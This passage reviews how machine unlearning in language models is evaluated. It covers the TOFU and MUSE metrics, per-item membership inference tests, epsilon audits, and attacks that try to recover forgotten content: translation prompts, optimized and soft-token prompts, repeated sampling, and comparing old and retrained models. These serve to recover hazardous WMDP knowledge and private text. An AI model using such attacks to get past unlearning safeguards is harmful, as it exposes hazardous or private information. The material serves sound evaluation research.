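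This reversed test needs probabilities calculated over the model's whole vocabulary. For their main results, Cooper and colleagues allow only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which gives 89.6% of the 50-token controls a probability of exactly zero. With so many controls tied at zero, no candidate could have an unusually low probability. They also ran their test over the whole vocabulary, where every passage has a probability above zero, and still found more memorization with 50 tokens than with 10.

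Broken matching can also produce false alarms. Many unlearning methods also train the model on the retain set to protect its other abilities. This may preserve its predictions for older text better than for the newer text used as a control. A forget-set passage in the older style could then score above the controls even if the model had completely forgotten it.

A developer cooperating with the tester could reduce these problems by mixing unseen texts into the forget set before unlearning and using only those texts as controls. The candidates and the controls would then go through the same procedure. They would still not match exactly, because the model initially assigns much higher probability to the memorized passages than to the unseen ones, and many methods change some probabilities more than others. The extra texts could also change how unlearning affects the rest of the model, so the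 results might not apply to a model unlearned without them.

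## Comparing ordinary outputs with the control's

In the simplest comparison, the tester gives the unlearned model and the control the same plain questions or text openings, without any attack, and compares their outputs. TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks from 2024, established how such tests are done, and researchers still use both. Each uses a single control and reduces the comparison to a few numbers, which are easy to misread.

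### TOFU and the truth ratio

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional writers, so that no model could know them from pretraining. GPT-4 wrote their biographies from attributes chosen in advance, such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. With a looser prompt, GPT-4 had given most writers birth years in the 1970s and book titles containing words like "echoes" and "whispers". A control trained on some of those writers could have guessed details about the others.

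The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 writers (40, 200 or 400 of the 4,000 questions). The control trains only on the remaining questions.

One possible score is the overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer, but part of this overlap has nothing to do with knowledge. On a scale where 1 means that every word of the reference answer appears in order, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on any of the writers and 0.98 afterwards. An example in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the 0.36. When asked which of Edward Patrick Sullivan's books most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist, a control invented a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and built the rest of its sentence from the question. About a third of the reference answer's words therefore appear in its answer in the right order.

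For their main test of forgetting, Maini and colleagues use the *truth ratio*, which compares how likely the model finds wrong answers with how likely it finds the right one:

R(q) = [average over wrong answers w of P(w | q)^(1/|w|)] / P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here q is the question, a is a reworded version of the right answer, and |a| is its length in tokens. The five wrong answers follow the same sentence pattern as a. For a question about Carmen Montenegro's main genre, the right answer is historical fiction and one wrong answer is romance. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. The right answer has to be reworded because the model may give a higher probability to the exact wording it trained on.

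If a model gives the right answer a typical probability of 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, R is 0.25. If it gives right and wrong answers the same probability, R is 1. The control won't have an R of 1 on every question, because some answers are easier to guess than others. Lu and colleagues found that the probabilities a retrained model gave to TOFU's forgotten answers varied widely, so no single low value is the right target for all of them.

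Some later papers, including *GUARD* (2025) and *Replay What Matters* (2026), replace the ordinary average in the formula with a geometric mean, which a single very unlikely answer can lower sharply. If the right answer scores 0.4, four wrong answers score 0.5 each, and a fifth scores 0.01, the original formula gives an R of about 1.0, as if the model knew nothing, while the geometric mean gives 0.57. Truth ratios from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

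### What "forget quality" measures

To compare the models, Maini and colleagues calculate R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the control. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's R is at most x, and F_C(x) the same share for the control. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

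D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_C(x)|

The test uses D and the number of questions to calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it the *forget quality* and treat a high value as a sign of strong forgetting. When they compared a model trained on all the writers with a control that had not seen 20 of them, the p-value on the questions about those 20 was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

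A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ. A high one may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference, as these calculations show:

| Forget set | Questions | Largest gap D that passes at the 5% level | p-value if D is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 writers | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 writers | 200 | 0.135 | 0.0006 |
| 20 writers | 400 | 0.095 | 0.0000002 |

Suppose the control's R is below 0.5 on 4 of 40 questions, and the unlearned model's is below 0.5 on 16. If that is the largest gap between their distributions, D is 0.30 and the p-value is about 0.054. The unlearned model passes, although it rates the right answer as clearly more likely on 12 more questions than the control does. With 400 questions, it would fail with a gap a third as large. Forget quality therefore can't show whether a method works better on 2 writers (40 questions) than on 20 (400 questions).

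The p-value is also calculated as if the two sets of ratios were independent samples, but in TOFU both models answer the same questions. A question that is easy to guess for one model is usually easy for the other, which brings the two curves closer together and makes the test easier to pass. Researchers should publish D and the number of questions with the p-value. To claim that the models match, they need an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the gap is smaller than a limit set in advance.

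The first results, from January 2024, were poor even by this lenient standard. Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5. When they tried to remove 2 writers from Llama-2-7B, every method had a p-value of 0.01 or less, which with 40 questions means a gap of at least 0.375. Some methods scored well on the larger forget sets but left the model unusable. After two passes of one method, Llama-2-7B ended its answer to a question about a writer's plans with "running running running".

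### Later criticism of forget quality

Forget quality can improve while a model continues to recite the answers, yet papers such as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still report it. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 2 writers from Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality, which they report as the logarithm of the p-value (0 is a perfect match), improved from −20.73 to −5.03. The unlearned model still answered, word for word, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Unlike his birthplace, these details can't be guessed from his name.

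When Cho and colleagues replaced the reworded right answers with the original ones, the score dropped to −31.05. Gradient ascent had made the reworded answers less likely, but the original answers were still very likely. The exact figure is doubtful, because they describe the scores as base-10 logarithms and the smallest possible p-value with 40 questions per model is about 10⁻²³. This doubt doesn't affect the evidence from the recited answers. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure, so the measure misleads only someone who mistakes the improvement for success.

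Cho and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and calculate how likely both models find them:

FADE = E_C[log(P_C(x) / P_U(x))] + E_U[log(P_U(x) / P_C(x))]

E_C is an average over answers x sampled from the control, and E_U is an average over answers sampled from the unlearned model. FADE is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. If the control gives each a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, FADE is about 0.88, using natural logarithms. Because training runs differ by chance, Cho and colleagues also measure how much FADE this variation produces on its own.

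Of five unlearning methods tested on TOFU, many made the model less like the control than it had been before unlearning. A model can become less like the control without remembering more. For example, if an unlearned model refuses every question about the forgotten writers and the control usually attempts an answer, the unlearned model has a high FADE, although its refusals reveal none of the answers. That result would count against the method in a privacy test but not in a copyright test.

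### MUSE: wording, knowledge and traces of training

Besides the Harry Potter novels, MUSE has a second forget set, a collection of BBC articles published after August 2023. Lee and colleagues use three measures on each. For *verbatim memorization*, they give the model the beginning of a passage and score how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. For *knowledge memorization*, they score its answers to questions about the text. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The third measure, *PrivLeak*, tests whether someone could tell that the model was trained on the forget set.

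PrivLeak uses membership inference. Lee and colleagues score texts with a method that looks at the probabilities of each text's least likely tokens, since these tend to rise when a model trains on the text. They then compare the forget set with similar texts that the model never saw. The result is an AUC, the probability that a random text from the forget set ranks above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two groups at all. The last step is a comparison with the control:

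PrivLeak = (AUC_U − AUC_C) / AUC_C

The control is needed because the forget set may be easier or harder to predict than the unseen texts, even for a model trained on neither. If the control's AUC is 0.50, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.70 has a PrivLeak of (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%, and one with an AUC of 0.30 has a PrivLeak of −40%.

In MUSE, a low AUC suggests that the model still remembers the forget set. Most work on membership inference uses the opposite convention, in which a higher AUC means that the attack is better at recognising training text, so 0.70 would suggest that the model still remembers. MUSE's base model, which trained on the whole forget set, has an AUC of almost 0 on the news articles, so MUSE must give the highest rank to the texts that the model finds least likely. An AUC of 0.30 therefore means that the model still finds the forgotten texts more likely than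 unseen ones, and 0.70 means over-forgetting. An attacker can exploit either, since reversing the ranking turns an AUC of 0.30 into 0.70.

If the control's AUC is exactly 0.50, reversing the ranking changes only the sign of PrivLeak. For the news articles, the control's AUC is 0.47, so the size changes too. The base model's PrivLeak is about −100%, but with the usual ranking it would be (1 − 0.53)/0.53, or about 89%. Researchers who compare results from different implementations should check which ranking each one uses.

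These are some of Lee and colleagues' results for the news articles:

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | PrivLeak | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Control | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization, with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |
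| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

As with the novels, the control scores well above zero. The three measures can disagree about the same model. Negative preference optimization left the model far worse than the control at continuing the articles but much better at answering questions about them, so the model had forgotten too much of the wording and kept much of the knowledge. Who's Harry Potter came within about one point of the control on wording, but its PrivLeak was close to the maximum, so an attacker could easily tell the forgotten articles from unseen ones.

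Of the eight methods tested on the news articles, gradient ascent came closest to Lee and colleagues' target range for PrivLeak, −5% to 5%. But it also wrecked the model, as it did with the novels. Such a model may assign all articles such low probability that the forgotten ones no longer stand out. A PrivLeak score therefore means little without evidence that the model still works.

Models with similar scores may also have changed in different ways internally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how much 12 unlearning methods change the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. It uses TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, the RMU method changed this sensitivity by 7.05% on the forget set and 6.04% on related text that the model should keep. A variant, Adaptive-RMU,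 changed it by 6.43% and 6.62% respectively. The paper classes RMU as partly confined to its target and Adaptive-RMU as mainly affecting related text. However, the figures for related text have a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so these two results don't firmly support the distinction. The paper also compares the unlearned models only with the base model, so the results can't show how much retraining would have changed this sensitivity.

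### Testing one item at a time

Forget quality and PrivLeak both summarise the whole forget set, so, like averages, they can hide individual failures. Suppose R on two questions is 0.4 and 1.2 for the control, but 1.2 and 0.4 for the unlearned model. The two sets of ratios are identical, so D is zero, even though the unlearned model's R differs from the control's on both questions.

Pooling also weakens membership inference. Suppose a control gives a standard legal notice a typical probability of 0.95 per token and a private letter 0.20. After unlearning, the model gives them 0.90 and 0.40. An attacker who classifies every text above 0.5 as retained will flag the notice and miss the letter, which the model still partly retains. To avoid this, the attacker has to know what each text's probability would be if the model had not been trained on it.

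Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built such a test, U-LiRA. For each item it works as follows:

1. Train many models on random samples of data that include the item, then unlearn the item from each of them.
2. Train the same number of models without the item.
3. Record the probability w that each model gives to the correct output for the item, and convert it to log(w/(1 − w)), which makes the values closer to a normal distribution.
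4. Fit one normal curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the models that never saw the item.
5. Calculate the same value, o, for the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

If N_U(o) and N_C(o) are these heights, the estimated probability that the model was trained on the item and then unlearned it is

N_U(o) / [N_U(o) + N_C(o)]

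For example, suppose the values average 2 for the unlearned models and 0 for the models that never saw the item, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A tested model with a value of 1.5 then has a 73% chance of having unlearned the item. If unlearning worked perfectly, the curves would coincide and this chance would always be 50%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. From each classifier, they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 pictures, producing 10,240 unlearned models. For each picture, this gave them 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. The models that had never seen a picture had also gone through unlearning, but of other pictures.

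Without unlearning, both U-LiRA and a pooled attack were right more than 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Against the two best unlearning methods, the pooled attack fell below 55%, which suggests nearly complete forgetting. But U-LiRA generally did better, even though the pooled attack had the advantage of training on outputs from the model it was attacking. The results also varied between pictures, and unlearning made some easier to detect. Two of the methods increased leakage for more than half of the training pictures outside the forget set. The two attacks differed in a similar way on PaLM 2, a language model.

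Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even U-LiRA understates leakage, because Hayes and colleagues tested randomly chosen items and most items are hard to detect. Their framework, RULI, targets the items most likely to leak and uses two separate tests. The privacy test measures how well one can tell, from the unlearned model alone, whether an item was unlearned or was never in the training data. The efficacy test measures how well one can tell whether an output for the item came from an unlearned or a retrained model. The two tests can give different results. For example, if unlearning makes a model worse at everything, its outputs will differ from a retrained model's, but the damage may affect forgotten and unseen items equally and so not help to tell them apart.

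RULI's results give the *true positive rate*, the share of unlearned items that the attack correctly identifies, when it wrongly flags 1% of the others. Random guessing would identify 1%. After gradient ascent on seven-token sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the attack identified up to 54%. The sequences were chosen because they were vulnerable, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. The worst case is still the relevant one for a privacy test, which has to hold for each person.

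### Estimating epsilon with many retrained models

The 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also compared outputs item by item, but expressed the difference as the ε in the privacy definition. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results. The 1,121 teams had to make an age predictor forget some of the people in its training photographs, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

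For each forgotten photograph, the organisers collected one confidence value from each of many unlearned models and many retrained ones. They then tried a range of rules for telling the two groups apart. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones, and δ a small allowance for rare exceptions. The estimate is

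ε = max{ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]}

The organisers kept the largest ε that any rule produced. For example, if δ is 0, FPR is 20% and FNR is 5%, the rule classifies 80% of the unlearned models and 5% of the retrained ones as unlearned. The ratio is 16, and ε is ln 16, or about 2.8. The organisers then gave each photograph a score that halved with every 0.5 increase in ε. They averaged the scores and reduced the average if the model was less accurate than a retrained one.

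The competition used 512 retrained models and 512 unlearned ones, all from a single original model. The later analysis mostly used 1,024 new models of each kind in each of 20 repetitions, or more than 20,000 retrained models. The smaller design underestimated one leading entry but otherwise left the ranking stable, which matters to anyone without the compute for the full version. The original test is still hard to repeat. Licensing restrictions made its photographs unavailable, so *When unlearning is free* (2025) applied the metric to other pictures.

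Triantafillou and colleagues also tested how well their metric agrees with a simpler one, the *accuracy gap*. This is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set, or the size of the excess over control. Several methods with similar gaps had very different scores on the competition's metric. So, at least for image classifiers, an average excess near zero is weak evidence that a model matches the control on each item, though it can be enough to support a claim about only the average.

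A small estimated ε doesn't prove that the unlearning worked, because a better rule for separating the models might reveal a larger difference. The estimate can also be too high by chance, because the organisers chose the best rule using the same models on which they measured its errors. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the ranking of methods held when they varied this part of the procedure.

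### Auditing a claimed guarantee

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical proof that ε is below a stated value. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, present a test that can disprove such a claim. The auditor divides some of the data into batches, trains a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, and then unlearns that half. Given only the unlearned model's outputs, the auditor guesses which batches the model was trained on and may skip the uncertain ones. After many runs, a formula converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

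The auditor can compare unlearned models directly with each other, without a control model. Whichever batches a model unlearns, it should end up close to the same control, which was trained only on the retain set. If two unlearned models are each within ε of that control, they are within 2ε of each other.

With two batches, the model trains on one and then unlearns it, and the auditor guesses which one it was. If the guesses are right 90% of the time for either batch, the auditor names the first batch nine times as often when the model trained on it as when the model trained on the second. The claimed guarantee allows a ratio of at most e^(2ε), so ε must be at least (ln 9)/2, or about 1.1. A claimed ε of 0.5 would be false, because it allows at most 73% correct guesses. A real audit also subtracts a margin for chance, so that it rarely rejects a true claim.

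Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the auditor on pictures and on Shakespeare's text. For two methods with proofs, its lower bounds on ε were very small and didn't contradict the claims. For methods without proofs, such as gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. At an ε of 50, an outcome may be e^50 (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely from the unlearned model as from the control, so the definition offers practically no protection.

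A bound this high shows that the method leaves a very clear trace, but not that anyone could recover the text. Over-forgetting can also leave such a trace. A low bound shows only that this auditor failed to find a trace. The auditor has more information than most attackers, since it knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. The test covers only guarantees with δ = 0, not the weaker ones that allow rare exceptions.

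### What is practical for a language model

Maini and colleagues rejected the competition's approach for TOFU because training more than 500 copies of a large language model would take too much computation. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if testing it takes much more computation than retraining. A developer could reduce the computation per request by testing a method once and using it for many requests, but only with good evidence that it works equally well on new forget sets. Yu and colleagues' experiments on training order suggest that a method's performance may not carry over from one model to another.

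For content added in fine-tuning, a tester can usually train more than one control, and even a modest number allows a rough check of each question. With 19 controls, the tester can see whether the unlearned model's score on each question falls within the controls' range. If the unlearned model behaves like another control, it has a 2 in 20 chance of falling outside that range on any one question. On TOFU's largest forget set, the tester should expect about 40 of the 400 questions to fall outside by chance. If 120 do, the model probably differs from the controls, even if its average score matches theirs. The tester can't calculate an exact p-value from the excess by treating the questions as independent, because a single unusual training run can shift many answers at once. With only five controls, the chance of falling outside the range on any one question rises to one in three, so the check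 would miss all but large differences.

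## Comparing the results of prompt attacks

Plain questions can miss knowledge that unlearning has only made harder to reach, so testers also try prompts designed to bring it out. These prompts can also raise the score of the control model, which never saw the content.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried simple attacks, such as translating the questions or putting five answered questions on another subject before them, and reported accuracy increases of up to 1,750%. The largest increase came from a Llama model whose accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8% after translation into Farsi. Each question has four options, so 17.8% is still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The percentage increase is so large because the unlearned model had hardly answered anything before the translation.

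Their other figures are better evidence. When the model chose an option, it was right 51.4% of the time before the translation and 46.8% afterwards. It must therefore have answered about 2% of the questions before and 38% after, so the attack made it answer more often but no more accurately. The later accuracy is well above chance and about the same as the original model's, which suggests that knowledge remains. However, a model trained without the hazardous documents might also beat chance by using its knowledge of computing, and Doshi and Stickland didn't test one. They also report only the most effective of many attacks, and the best of many results tends to be high partly through luck.

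### Searching for a prompt with the answer in hand

Software makes an *optimized prompt* by adjusting text piece by piece until the model gives a chosen answer a high probability. The result often looks like gibberish. Because the software searches for a prompt that produces that answer, the prompt itself can end up supplying the answer. This risk is greatest when the tester runs a separate search for each question.

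Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried this on models that had never seen the content. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. A *soft token* is such a list that needn't correspond to any word, so the search has many more possible inputs to try. For questions from TOFU, they counted how many soft tokens they had to add before the model answered correctly.

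Llama 2 7B needed 3.07 soft tokens on average before any training on TOFU, 2.95 after training, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on the method. Llama 2 is older than the benchmark, so it can't have known anything about the invented authors before that training. The unlearning may still have failed, but this attack can't show that, because it works about as well on a model with nothing to remember.

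The counts varied so much between questions that this experiment could have missed a modest difference between the models. In a second, more direct experiment, Chen and colleagues made a model write 150 random characters by using a single soft token. With 94 possible characters, the string contains about 980 bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question). The string was almost certainly not in the training text, so the information must have come from the prompt. An ordinary token, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, carries only about 15 bits.

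### Could 100 ordinary tokens contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues raise the same suspicion about prompts made of ordinary tokens. They examine an attack that Łucki, Wei and colleagues published in 2024. It uses fewer than ten questions to search for a single 100-token prompt, which the tester then puts in front of every question. With this prompt, an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. Feng and colleagues compare the information in those answers with the capacity of the prompt:

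Answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Prompt: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

They conclude that the prompt may already contain enough information to produce the right answers.

The calculation shows that the answers would fit in the prompt, but not that the prompt contains them, since any 100 tokens have the same capacity. A search can put into a prompt only information it has access to. The correct options for ten questions amount to at most 20 bits, and everything else has to come from the models involved. This attack uses two models, because the search is also designed to make the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original's. Some of the original's knowledge could reach the prompt this way, though the search compares the models only on the few questions it uses.

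The 1,430-bit figure is also too high, because it counts two bits for every correct answer even though a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If U is 55% and g is 25% in the formula U = r + (1 − r)g, then r is 40%. Knowing the answers to 40% of the questions would therefore be enough, and that takes 1,040 bits. An ideal code that tolerates errors would need only about 380 bits. This correction leaves more room in the prompt, which helps Feng and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't explain how answers that the search never used could have got into the prompt.

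Their next experiment used a model from which the search could get those answers. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted, meaning it had more or less memorized the test. They used seven questions to search for a prompt on this model, then gave the prompt to the original model. The original model's accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt injected knowledge. That may be right, but the tested model was not a never-trained control. It had probably learned some biology in pretraining, and it scored about 15 points above chance without the prompt. The prompt may only have made it better at using what it knew or at choosing an answer letter. Either way, the model had not undergone unlearning, so none of the 13.9-point rise was recovery of forgotten knowledge. A similar rise in an unlearned model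 is therefore not enough to show that an attack recovered forgotten knowledge.

A better experiment would use unrelated, invented facts, so that a control model could neither know them nor infer one from another. Researchers would use the same few questions to search for two prompts, one on a model overfitted to all the facts and one on the control. They would then try both prompts on the control and score it only on the remaining questions. If the prompt found on the overfitted model helped more, it would probably contain some of the answers.

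To confirm this, the researchers could overfit another model to a shuffled answer key and search for a prompt on that model. If the new prompt pushed the control towards the wrong answers in the shuffled key, the prompt must have supplied those answers, because a prompt that only helped with the test in general couldn't have that effect.

### The format of the answers

The result of an attack also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. With the optimized prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they took the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they checked what it wrote in open generation. They suspect that the attack improves only the model's multiple-choice performance and so overstates its knowledge.

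They may be right, but the difference between the two figures doesn't establish it, because the formats have different baselines. A model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the letters right. If it has to write out a technical answer without seeing the options, it will almost never be right by chance, and 26.3% would be substantial. If the scorer instead matches each response to the nearest of the four options, 26.3% is about what guessing would give. Invented control scores show how much this matters:

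| Format | Unlearned model | Control | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely letter | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Written answer, without options | 26 | 3 | 23 |

In this example, the format with the lower score gives much stronger evidence that knowledge remains. A tester should therefore run the control in every format and report the excess for each one separately.

### Short prompts as evidence of memorization

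Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use prompt searches to define memorization. They ask how short a prompt can be and still make the model produce a given text exactly. The *adversarial compression ratio* of a text y is

ACR(y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt from which greedy decoding produces y, and the bars mean length in tokens. If the ratio is above 1, the text is longer than the prompt, and the idea is that the model must have supplied the rest from memory. Another possible threshold is the ratio that a general-purpose compression program achieves on the same text.

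Feng and colleagues recommend measures like this as a strict standard for tests of unlearning. If a forget-set text still counts as memorized afterwards, they would conclude that the unlearning failed. They also cite a comparison of U with B in which the ratio for Harry Potter material stayed the same after an attempt to unlearn it. But if a model that had never read the books needed prompts of the same length, the unchanged ratio would not show whether U still had them memorized.

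Cooper and colleagues tested the method on text a model can't have seen. For comparison, they first used it on a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce the 17-token quotation, a ratio of 1.21. They then found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, a ratio of 1.05. Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. If any ratio above 1 counts as memorization, the model had memorized both quotations.

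One weakness of the check is that a prompt can contain words from its target. The prompt for Brunson's remark contains several, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario", while the one for Gretzky's line contains none. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, which might bring Brunson's ratio below 1, but they haven't validated the penalty.

They also relaxed the definition, because prompts that the published code marked as successful often failed to produce the text. They accepted a prompt if the target's tokens had a typical probability of at least 0.9. Brunson's remark has 23 tokens, so the probability of the whole remark could be as low as 9%. The check therefore doesn't show that the remark would pass under the original definition.

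A threshold of 1 is also doubtful for a more general reason. Doshi and Stickland report that Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, has a perplexity of 7.9 on ordinary web text. The model can predict much of this text, so it needs only about 3 bits per token, on average, to specify it. At that rate, a 23-token sentence needs about 70 bits, while 22 freely chosen tokens can carry 330. A prompt can therefore be shorter than a sentence and still carry more than enough information to specify it. A compression program is a poor substitute for the control because it can't predict English as well as a language model can. The tester should run the same search on the control and compare the lengths of the shortest prompts.

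### Many attempts at the same question

An attacker who doesn't get the answer at first can simply ask again. If each sampled answer has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A control that guesses correctly 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. The table compares this control with an unlearned model that is right 5% of the time.

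| Attempts | Unlearned model | Control | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.3% | 21.8 |
| 30 | 78.5% | 45.5% | 33.1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 86.7% | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The models are the same in every row, yet the excess rises to 33 points and then disappears. A tester can make it look large or small by choosing the number of attempts. It is safer to report the whole curve, along with each model's success rate per attempt.

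*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. In its tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, this score rose sharply with k for almost all existing unlearning methods. One example, based on MUSE's news articles, includes a control. The question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. With greedy decoding, three unlearned models wrote irrelevant text and the control wrote a list of meaningless codes, but all four produced 669 at least once in 64 samples. The control may have guessed a number near 666, or learned of the change from another article. The example is therefore no evidence that the unlearned models remember the number, unless they produce it more often than the control.

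Picking the most revealing answer also requires knowing the right one. By choosing among 64 answers, the tester can supply up to 6 bits of information. If the answers contained several different numbers, someone who didn't already know the right one couldn't tell which to believe. It is therefore useful for a privacy test to show whether the right answer is the most common one, as well as whether it appears at all.

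Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method brings their measure almost to zero on TOFU, even with 128 samples. That may be over-forgetting, because a control would probably guess at least some details about the invented authors correctly in 128 attempts.

### When the attacker has the original model

Even exact unlearning doesn't protect deleted text from someone who kept the old model. *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), published at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, studies an attacker who can see the token probabilities of both the old model and the unlearned one. This is realistic for open models, because users keep old downloads.

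The experiment compares two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the first on a full dataset and the second on that dataset with a tenth of the data removed. The second model is both the unlearned model and a control. The attacker has the beginning of each deleted text, or its question, and tries to recover the rest. The attack favours tokens to which the first model gives a much higher probability than the second does.

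Suppose the original model gives "headache" a probability of 30% as the next word in a patient's notes and "asthma" 20%, while the retrained model also gives "headache" 30% but gives "asthma" 2%. On its own, the original model would write "headache", but the tenfold difference for "asthma" suggests that it was in the deleted notes. The table gives the percentage of deleted texts that the attack recovered in full. The patient notes are synthetic.

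| Model and data | Retrained model alone | Original alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, news | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Patient notes | 0 | 14 | 21 |

Attacking the retrained model alone reveals almost nothing about the deleted texts, as expected, since that model never saw them. The combined attack gets its information from the original model and uses the retrained one to recognise which of the original's predictions depend on the deleted data. Its success therefore doesn't mean that the texts are still in the retrained model.

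It does show a limit of using the control as a standard. If an unlearned model scores the same as the control, an attacker who has only the unlearned model learns no more from it than they would from the control. But an attacker who also has the original model may still learn more from the two together than from the original alone.

The extra risk may exist even if the retrained model isn't released, though. The pretrained model from before the fine-tuning may never have seen the deleted texts either, and anyone can download the pretrained versions of Phi-1.5 and Llama 2. A tester should try the attack with the pretrained model in place of the retrained one. If the pretrained model helped the attacker as much, releasing the retrained model would have added little risk.

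The same attack gives a misleading ranking of unlearning methods, with exact unlearning last. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, it recovered 12.0% of the texts using the exactly retrained model, but only 7.3% to 9.0% using models from six approximate methods. Wu, Pang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the damage that approximate methods do, which makes the comparison between the two models less informative. They also used a weaker attack setting against the approximate methods, which may explain part of the difference.

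Knowing the unlearning method can also help an attacker. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, recovered up to 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by choosing the letters and digits the model ranked least likely. This worked because unlearning had pushed the correct ones to the bottom of its ranking. A control would add little here, because a model that never saw the postcodes would almost never get one right. The postcodes were fictitious, the format allows 17.6 million of them, and the attack didn't use the answers.

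### Running the same attack on both models

A fair comparison gives the attacker the same resources against the unlearned model and the control:

1. Divide the questions into two parts. Search for prompts with one part and score the models only on the other. Keep all questions about the same person or event in the same part, so that the search can't give away related answers.
2. Set the budget in advance. It includes the length of the prompt, the number of search steps and restarts, the number of sampled answers, and any access to the weights or the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing an "injection budget", such as the number of bits that a prompt can carry.
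3. Run a fresh search on each model, including the base model, and choose the final prompts by their results on the search questions.
4. Try the unlearned model's prompt on the control and the control's prompt on the unlearned model.
5. Repeat the searches from several random starting points and report how much the scores vary.

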